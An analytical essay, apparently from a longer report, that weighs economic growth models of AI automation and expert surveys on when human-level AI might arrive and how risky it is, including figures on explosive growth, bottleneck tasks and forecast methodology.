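Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told *The Guardian* in 2025 that the change from AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reports in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*. He has also compared AGI to the Industrial Revolution, describing it as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He repeated the comparison in a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June.

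How much growth this implies depends on what counts as the Industrial Revolution. The table shows the annual growth needed to match three past increases in a tenth of the time, and the annual growth needed if the gain is also ten times as large.

| Past increase | Size | In a tenth of the time | Also ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| British output per worker, 1770–1860 | 1.64-fold in 90 years | 5.7% a year | 25% a year |
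| World income per person, 1850–2000, unadjusted | 7.7-fold in 150 years | 15% a year | 32% a year |
| World income per person, 1850–2000, adjusted for new goods | 22-fold in 150 years | 23% a year | 43% a year |

Repeating Britain's early industrialisation at ten times the speed would take growth of 5.7 per cent a year, which China has exceeded for decades at a time. Fitting the whole 22-fold rise into 15 years would take about 23 per cent a year, which is within the range given for Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Hassabis's "ten times bigger" could even mean ten times as many doublings, which would make people about 27 trillion times richer, though he presumably didn't intend that. His phrase is better understood as conveying scale than as a forecast.

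History gives some reason to expect AI to spread faster than steam did. Electricity took half as long as steam to raise productivity. Between 1974 and 1990, computers and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, more than steam ever added in Britain, and Crafts concluded that their effect had appeared quite fast. But three technologies in two countries are too few to establish a trend, and none of them is evidence for a tenfold speed-up. Much of the delay came from building things such as boilers, railways and new factories, and software can speed up only part of that work.

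The Industrial Revolution is better evidence that economic change can be very large than that it can be fast. Income per person multiplied many times once innovation became self-sustaining, so another very large increase is not absurd. But the earlier increase took many decades of investment and invention, and it doesn't show that AI would start a similar process.

A faster transition could also be harder on workers. If everything happened ten times as quickly, a 60-year pause in wage growth would last only six years, but the collapse in weavers' pay, which took 25 years, would take two and a half. Workers would have far less time to retrain, and governments would have less time to respond.

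Crafts warns against using the Industrial Revolution as a template for technology that rapidly replaces workers, because the Industrial Revolution didn't greatly reduce labour's share of income. Allen's account is more pessimistic, and it gives limited reassurance about how a similar pause in wage growth would end. In his model, wages recovered because the new capital still required workers. If machines could do the work without people, more investment would not necessarily raise wages.

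## Growth models of machines that replace human labour

Economists have used models of ordinary growth to work out what might happen if machines replaced human workers. If machines could do every job cheaply, most of these models predict growth many times faster than today's, so human-level AI would also be transformative. The prediction is much less certain if even a few essential tasks still need people.

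### Machines as extra workers

The models build on the Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), in which output (Y) depends on technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L). With α at 0.3, doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23 per cent, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. A bakery that keeps buying ovens without hiring more bakers gains less from each new oven. Investment therefore can't keep an economy growing for long unless technology improves or the workforce grows, and firms can't manufacture workers as they can machines.

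If machines did everything that workers do, a bakery could buy a robot baker with each oven. Doubling both would double its output, so returns to investment would no longer fall. If K stands for all machines, including those that replace workers, the production function becomes Y = A × K. Suppose people invest a share s of output each year and a fraction d of the machines wears out. The stock of machines and output then both grow at a rate of s × A − d.

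For example, if $1 of machines produces $1 of output a year, people invest 20 per cent of output in new machines, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. If machines cost half as much, so that $1 of them produces $2 of output a year, the economy grows by 35 per cent a year. Growth therefore depends as much on the price of a machine worker as on its abilities.

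Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated how low that price would have to be for the economy to grow by more than 30 per cent a year. They assumed that technology did not improve and used American figures for capital and the workforce. In their model, the computing hardware and electricity for one machine worker can cost at most $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people invest. If they invest 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated that the actual cost was also about $15,000, assuming that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second.

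Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher. If they are right, a machine worker would cost $150,000, and explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices. Computing hardware was halving in price about every two and a half years, and at that rate its price would fall tenfold in about eight years. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and huge demand for chips could push up their price.

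More machine workers might also only produce more of today's goods, and people might have little use for a hundred times as much of them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this objection, but point out that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest people would multiply output many times without any new technology.

### Feedback through research

Better technology comes from research, which machines could also do. Economists often describe this with an idea-production equation:

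g_A = c × R^λ / A^φ

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the American economy. If λ is 1, φ is about 3.1. Each time technology doubles, it takes about 8.6 (2^3.1) times as much research effort to keep it growing at the same rate.

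For technology to grow steadily, R^λ and A^φ have to grow at the same rate, so technology grows at 0.32 times the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by about 1.3 per cent. If research effort stops growing, technological progress slows. On this view, growth in rich countries has depended on a growing number of researchers, and it will probably slow as populations stop growing.

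Machines that could replace researchers would change this, because extra output could fund more machine researchers, which would improve technology and raise output again. Growth accelerates if β + λ/φ is greater than 1, where β measures how strongly output responds to all the inputs that people can accumulate by investing. With λ/φ at 0.32, β has to exceed 0.68. Ordinary capital gives a β of only about 0.3. If machines can also replace workers, β could be close to 1, with the remainder due to inputs that people can't produce, such as land. With β at 1, doubling the stock of machines eventually multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5.

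This is a version of the feedback that Kremer and Roodman used to explain growth before the twentieth century, with machines taking the place of extra people. Physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration, but the models don't show how soon.

### How likely is explosive growth?

In a 2021 study for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson asked whether world output might grow by more than 30 per cent a year at some time before 2100, which he called explosive growth. He took the possibility seriously because feedback between people and ideas seemed to explain why growth had accelerated over thousands of years, and because models designed to explain the steady growth since 1900 also predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. He also argued that even someone who distrusts all the models shouldn't rule it out. In the data he used, annual growth rose from 0.03 per cent in 5000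 BCE to 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent after 1900, so people who expected it to stay within its past range would have been wrong twice. This last argument depends on the early data, which Garfinkel had good reason to doubt.

In the main text, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth at more than 10 per cent. In an appendix he gave a best estimate of about 30 per cent, which he reached in steps:

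| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any remote job as well as a top human worker | 45% |
| If so, such AI would tend to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| If so, no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| All three | 27% |

A small chance of explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about 28 per cent. Davidson warned that on a different day he might have said 15 or 60 per cent. He gave a higher probability, about 40 per cent, to growth staying near or below the bottom of its recent range. The 75 per cent is the least well supported figure in the table, because he had done very little research on bottlenecks, which are the critics' main concern.

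Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. The three in favour were the feedback through research, the rapid growth of a machine workforce, and a one-off jump in output as machines took over most tasks. They thought none of the objections was decisive, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. But they warned against high confidence because the models have to describe an economy quite unlike any economists have observed.

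### Bottleneck tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain how machines could take over a lot of work without causing explosive growth. They treat AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation and argue that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Farming, for example, once made up most of the economy. Machines made it far more productive, but people only want so much food, so they spent their extra income on other things. Farming is now such a small part of rich economies that further improvements barely affect total output. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

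How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and output has a limit as long as one task stays fixed. An elasticity of 0.5 gives a particularly simple formula. For ten equally important tasks, with x₁ to x₁₀ standing for how much of each people or machines do, output is:

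Y = A × 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

Suppose A is 1 and ten workers each do one task, so that every x is 1 and output is 1. Machines then do nine of the tasks in unlimited quantities. The 1/x terms for those tasks fall to zero, leaving Y = 10 / (1/x₁₀), or 10x₁₀. Automating 90 per cent of tasks therefore raises output at most 10-fold if the tenth worker carries on alone, and at most 100-fold if the other nine join her and raise x₁₀ to 10.

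World income per person rose 22-fold between 1850 and 2000 in De Long's adjusted series. The first figure is less than half of that and the second is more than four times as large, so whether the change would match the Industrial Revolution depends on whether people can change jobs. It also depends on how long the process takes:

| Total rise in output | Annual growth over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
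|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 26% | 12% | 4.7% |
| 22-fold | 36% | 17% | 6.4% |
| 100-fold | 58% | 26% | 9.6% |

Even the 100-fold rise would have to happen in less than 18 years for growth to average 30 per cent a year. Growth would probably be uneven, though. If labour can move freely, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by only 23 per cent, while automating the ninth tenth quadruples it, because it halves the number of tasks that still need human labour.

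The limits are also very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Elasticity of substitution | Tasks that still need people | Maximum rise if labour stays | Maximum rise if labour moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 1/2 | 25% | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 1/3 | 10% | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 1/3 | 25% | 2-fold | 8-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, and consider one-third unusually low. These estimates are only a rough guide, because substituting machines for workers isn't the same as substituting one task for another. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of tasks that would still need people. These limits also assume unlimited machine work. If machines raised the amount of work done on every task tenfold, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation.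 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million machine workers, fewer than the number of people in the American workforce.

Davidson replied that the remaining bottlenecks might be temporary, because companies could reorganise work to avoid them and machines already capable of most thinking could help to automate the rest. Some people will always want a human carer or priest, but if even one country were happy with machines, it could grow explosively by itself. Even if some tasks remained, growth could be very fast for years before they began to limit it. These replies are reasonable, but the first works only if machines can eventually learn every essential task or people can do without it. A machine that met the AI Impacts definition of HLMI would satisfy this condition by definition, but one that met a definition covering "most"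 tasks might not.

Production could also be the bottleneck. Davidson describes a model from Aghion and colleagues in which machines do all the research but people still make all the goods. When technology doubles, output doubles and can fund about twice as much research, but sustaining the pace of progress takes 8.6 times as much. Growth speeds up while machines take over the research and then slows down. In this model, PASTA would not cause a lasting acceleration by itself. Davidson's best reply is that machine researchers would also work out how to automate production. He adds that in computing, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises much more slowly. By one measure of hardware performance, each doubling requires only about 15 per cent more research effort to sustain the pace, so the supply of machine workers could grow quickly even if the rest of technology did not.

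### Low estimates

Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) was much lower: AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. He used estimates that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of these within the decade, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested savings of about 27 per cent in labour costs, or about 14.4 per cent of the total cost of the tasks. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent.

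This is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which is more than steam power added to British growth between 1800 and 1830 but much less than it added at its peak. The calculation is a good guide to what tools like those of the early 2020s could do in ten years, but it doesn't cover machines that can replace most workers. If AI could profitably do half of all tasks and halve their cost, the same multiplication would give 25 per cent, which would still leave out any effect of AI on research. Acemoglu and Davidson can both be right because they made predictions about different machines and different periods.

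William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American economic data. If computers were beginning to replace labour across the economy, productivity growth should be speeding up, for example, and owners of capital should be receiving a growing share of income. According to Davidson's study, five of Nordhaus's seven tests, which used data up to 2014, suggested that the economy wasn't moving towards explosive growth. The other two suggested that it was, but that explosive growth wouldn't arrive until around 2100. The results made Davidson less confident of explosive growth before 2040, but had little effect on his view of the second half of the century, because a technology can advance a long way before it changes national statistics.

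Davidson also cites a survey in which experts on economic growth expected income per person to grow by about 2.1 per cent a year until 2100. Even their high estimates, which they gave only a one-in-ten chance of being too low, didn't exceed 6 per cent. The survey provided figures only for the twentieth century and didn't ask about AI, so the experts may not have had human-level machines in mind. But they were free to consider them, and their low forecasts are some evidence that they thought such machines unlikely or unimportant.

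### Energy, experiments and regulation

Machines need energy, land and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly 100-fold before reaching these limits, even with no improvement in efficiency. This is a convincing reply to the claim that the planet is already too full, but it doesn't show how quickly people could build the power stations. China has sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached about 15 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu think machines could help double that peak rate. However, China grew partly by adopting technology that other countries had already developed, which the leading economy couldn't do.

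Experiments such as clinical trials may be harder to speed up. Davidson replies that the rewards for removing such delays would be enormous, and that machine workers could think much faster than people. Faster thinking could reduce the number of experiments needed, for instance by choosing better drugs to test, but the remaining experiments would still be a bottleneck. Unreliable AI could also create bottlenecks, because people might have to check machines' work or make the important decisions themselves, even if machines had the skills to do so.

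Erdil and Besiroglu think AI regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rules would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, while any country that relaxed them could gain enormous wealth and military power. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got the machines and designs out anyway, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

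The English bans are a weak comparison because they were meant to keep the machines from foreigners, not to limit their use at home. Limits on use are also harder to evade than export bans, since a hospital can't replace its doctors as secretly as a smuggler can carry a blueprint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that local opponents stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Regulation seems more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it permanently, but a long enough delay could spread the gains over so many years that growth never reached 30 per cent.

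### Models since 2025

Many of the earlier models assume that machines can do a certain share of tasks. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, makes that share depend on the computing power and algorithms behind AI. Investment pays for more computing power, which makes more automation possible, and the resulting output can pay for further investment. The model also includes the costs of expanding quickly. Users can change the assumptions and compare the resulting growth paths, so *GATE* does not give a single forecast.

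In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the 2018 model of bottlenecks, considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. He notes that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive.

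Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a paper in April 2026 on feedback within AI research. It examines networks in which progress in one area speeds up progress in others. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, growth accelerates if the feedback loops are strong enough together, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. For example, better AI can improve its own algorithms and also earn money that pays for more chips.

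Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI could keep accelerating by improving its own algorithms, with no growth in human labour or computing power. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing AI models. Three quantities matter:

- how much extra research effort improves algorithmic efficiency
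- how much greater efficiency raises a model's score
- how much a higher score increases research effort

In their estimates, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, because both have been growing about threefold a year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort again, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

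The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure engineers at Anthropic reported. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, so a rise of 4.5 points would increase research effort by only about 48 per cent. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make the engineers almost 12 times as productive. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

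This conclusion is quite sensitive to the estimates used. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But the highest estimate they list for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent they observed. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. AI companies have most of the data needed to settle the question but have published little of it.

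Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not affect the whole economy. Programs can check a faster algorithm almost immediately, but finding out whether a new way of running a school works can take years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could advance very quickly in software and mathematics while making slow progress in less orderly fields. Bottlenecks could also slow the acceleration itself. If half the computation used to train a model goes to a process that AI can't improve, even reducing the other half to zero would only double efficiency.

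## Surveys of when experts expect human-level AI

Growth models describe what might happen once machines can replace workers, but not when that will be, so Davidson had to supply his own estimate. Other researchers have surveyed large numbers of experts.

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups: attendees of conferences on the theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited AI researchers. About 170 of the 550 people replied. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions by a year between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group. People who attend AGI conferences probably take the idea more seriously than most AI researchers do, so these groups may not represent the field.

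AI Impacts instead wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI venues. Its 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two machine-learning conferences, and it later added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results up to 2023. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives its figures in detail. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

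| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some reports give 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey. In their preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to small changes in the code and data cleaning.

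In 2016, surveyed experts expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years. By the end of 2024, they expected it in 18 years. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The addition of researchers from new publication venues doesn't explain this change, because in 2023 researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

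### How answers become a date

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance within 8 years. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent, which can differ from the date a typical respondent would choose. For example, if three people put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90, 35 and 25 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement.

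The form of the question affects the answers even more. AI Impacts gives half the respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and asks how many years each will take. It gives the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asks how likely the milestone is by then. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of about 2040 and 2057, and Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate. The shift towards earlier dates since the 2022 survey is better supported, since even 34 years is less than that survey's combined forecast of 37 years.

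AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 of these tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away and had less room to move, but 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016 had later expected dates than in 2016. The large change in the HLMI date may therefore reflect a general impression of fast progress more than a reassessment of what machines still couldn't do.

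### Why occupations come decades after tasks

The 2024 respondents put full automation of labour 56 years after HLMI. This is puzzling, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap has appeared in all four rounds. Grace and colleagues call it surprising and say they do not know the cause.

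Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering the other question might allow for a war or an economic collapse. But they would have to think such events very likely to explain the gap between the answers. If they gave HLMI a 90 per cent chance by 2098 in an undisturbed world, disruption would need a 44 per cent chance of preventing it to bring the figure down to 50 per cent.

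The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. In 2023 they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and medical professions (56). Someone who has just thought about everything a surgeon does may be less ready to believe a machine could do it all. The AI researchers surveyed also often chose work like their own, whose difficulties they know best and may overestimate.

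Respondents could also have misread the question. The preprint suggests that they may assume that occupations include physical work but tasks do not, or may give the date when employers will replace workers rather than when machines could do the work. Feasibility is easy to confuse with adoption. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe full automation in the AI Impacts survey as requiring economic deployment.

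The choice between naming years and naming probabilities can't explain the gap by itself, because AI Impacts uses both forms for both milestones.

Another set of answers supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area in 2023 would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. However, the date of HLMI depends on the slowest area rather than the median one.

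Question order and misreading together seem the most likely explanation. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about full automation without the list of occupations, and by checking whether they were thinking of adoption.

### Other forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50 per cent in about 2057,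 though this is approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit predictions, are much earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, the site's AGI question list gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900.

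| Forecasters | Milestone | Asked in | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Machines can do most professions | 2012–2013 | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can do every task | 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can do every occupation | 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2026 | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |
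| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2026 | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | "Weakly general AI" | 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | "First general AI system" | 2026 | October 2032 |

Experts sometimes give later dates for easier milestones. The institute's definition of AGI should be easier to meet than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and sets a looser limit on cost. But its experts expect AGI about 15 years later than AI Impacts' respondents expect HLMI. Part of the difference may arise because the institute asks when a majority of its panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after a suitable system is built. The two surveys also asked different people. The meaning of a claim like "experts expect human-level AI by 2042" therefore depends on which experts were asked and how the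 milestone was defined.

### How large a change experts expect

The institute also asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave level 8 a 35 per cent chance, level 9 a 24 per cent chance and level 10 an 11 per cent chance. Their expectations had risen since the institute first asked in the summer of 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the share who considered level 8 most likely grew from 38 to 53 per cent.

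Levels 9 and 10 roughly correspond to transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, since agriculture is one of his two comparisons. The experts gave a 35 per cent chance of a change that large by 2040, but only about a 20 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI exists. They may think that AI can transform society without matching people at nearly all office work. They may also have applied the scale loosely. In addition, the 35 per cent figure is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the AGI figures are medians.

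AI Impacts asked more directly whether human-level machines would lead to a transformation. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years. Respondents evidently thought human-level AI would probably be transformative, but not immediately, which fits models in which bottleneck tasks slow the acceleration.

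### Extinction and disempowerment

AI Impacts asks respondents how likely they think it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio, the median answer in the 2024 round was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, which is higher because some people gave very high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, a quarter of researchers answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more.

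A small change in opinion could have moved the median from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The mean was already 16.2 per cent in 2023, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

AI Impacts also asks two other versions of the question, one only about disasters that result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and the other about the next 100 years. A disaster caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than an AI disaster from any cause, yet in 2023 the median answer to the question about control was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the general question. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

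Respondents gave lower figures when they had to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9 per cent, even though they were asked to assume that HLMI would exist. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

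It isn't clear how many respondents were thinking of literal extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 results reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, leaving out the other half of the question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

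The same study raises a more serious doubt. College graduates' estimates fell by a factor of almost a million when they saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would be more likely to write 0 or 1 per cent than 5. She adds that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. This is a reasonable defence of the 5 per cent as an honest opinion, but it doesn't show that the opinion is well founded.

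Surveys that use a lower threshold for catastrophe get more alarming answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years, but a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

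Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question and got a median of 10 per cent, with much closer agreement than among people. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the results of expert surveys, so their answers are not an independent check on those surveys.

Concern about extinction also does not imply agreement about what to do. In the 2024 round, 34 per cent of respondents said faster progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 34 per cent said slower progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have changed since 2024, but the two surveys asked different questions.

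### Who answers, and how accurate they are

Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online post about the 2023 results, Paul Christiano considered the case where worried researchers are three times as likely as other researchers to take part. If they make up a share p of the field, they would make up 3p / (1 + 2p) of the respondents. So if 40 per cent of respondents were worried, only about 18 per cent of the field would be.

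Grace thinks the bias is much smaller. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5 per cent, as the whole sample. This makes it very unlikely that committed safety researchers produced the result. The match is weaker evidence against a milder bias, since researchers who consider all such forecasts pointless may ignore the invitation.

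Some biases probably make the forecast dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of the risks. AI Impacts also thinks that the 2024 sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples from. People at these companies may expect faster progress than academics do, although they have a financial interest in it.

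Nobody can yet check the long-range forecasts. Grace and colleagues point out that experts often predict the future of their own subject badly. Their respondents also disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, although the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for a short-range forecast of AI progress on software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the longest software task that a model can complete with 80 per cent success, measured by the time it takes a human expert. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the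 record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

This suggests that the panel underestimated progress in software, but it is weak evidence about when AI will meet a definition that also covers nursing and roofing. Surveys are currently a better guide to what experts believe, and to how much their answers depend on the definition and the form of the question, than to when human-level AI will arrive.

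## What tests and economic data show about present systems

OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, but neither tied his claim to a test. Some published tests do match the definitions of human-level AI fairly closely, and economists have started to measure how AI changes firms and jobs, so we can compare present systems with the thresholds for both human-level and transformative AI.

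### The claims of 2026

When Huang made the same claim in March, he had a test for it. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. This is a poor test of human-level ability, because almost nobody passes it and an AI might pass it by making a simple app that happened to become fashionable. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang did not mention the test in September, and an analyst told her that a company built by AI in this way was still hypothetical. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial reason to make the claim. Huang runs Nvidia, and OpenAI trained Astra on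 about 100,000 of its chips.

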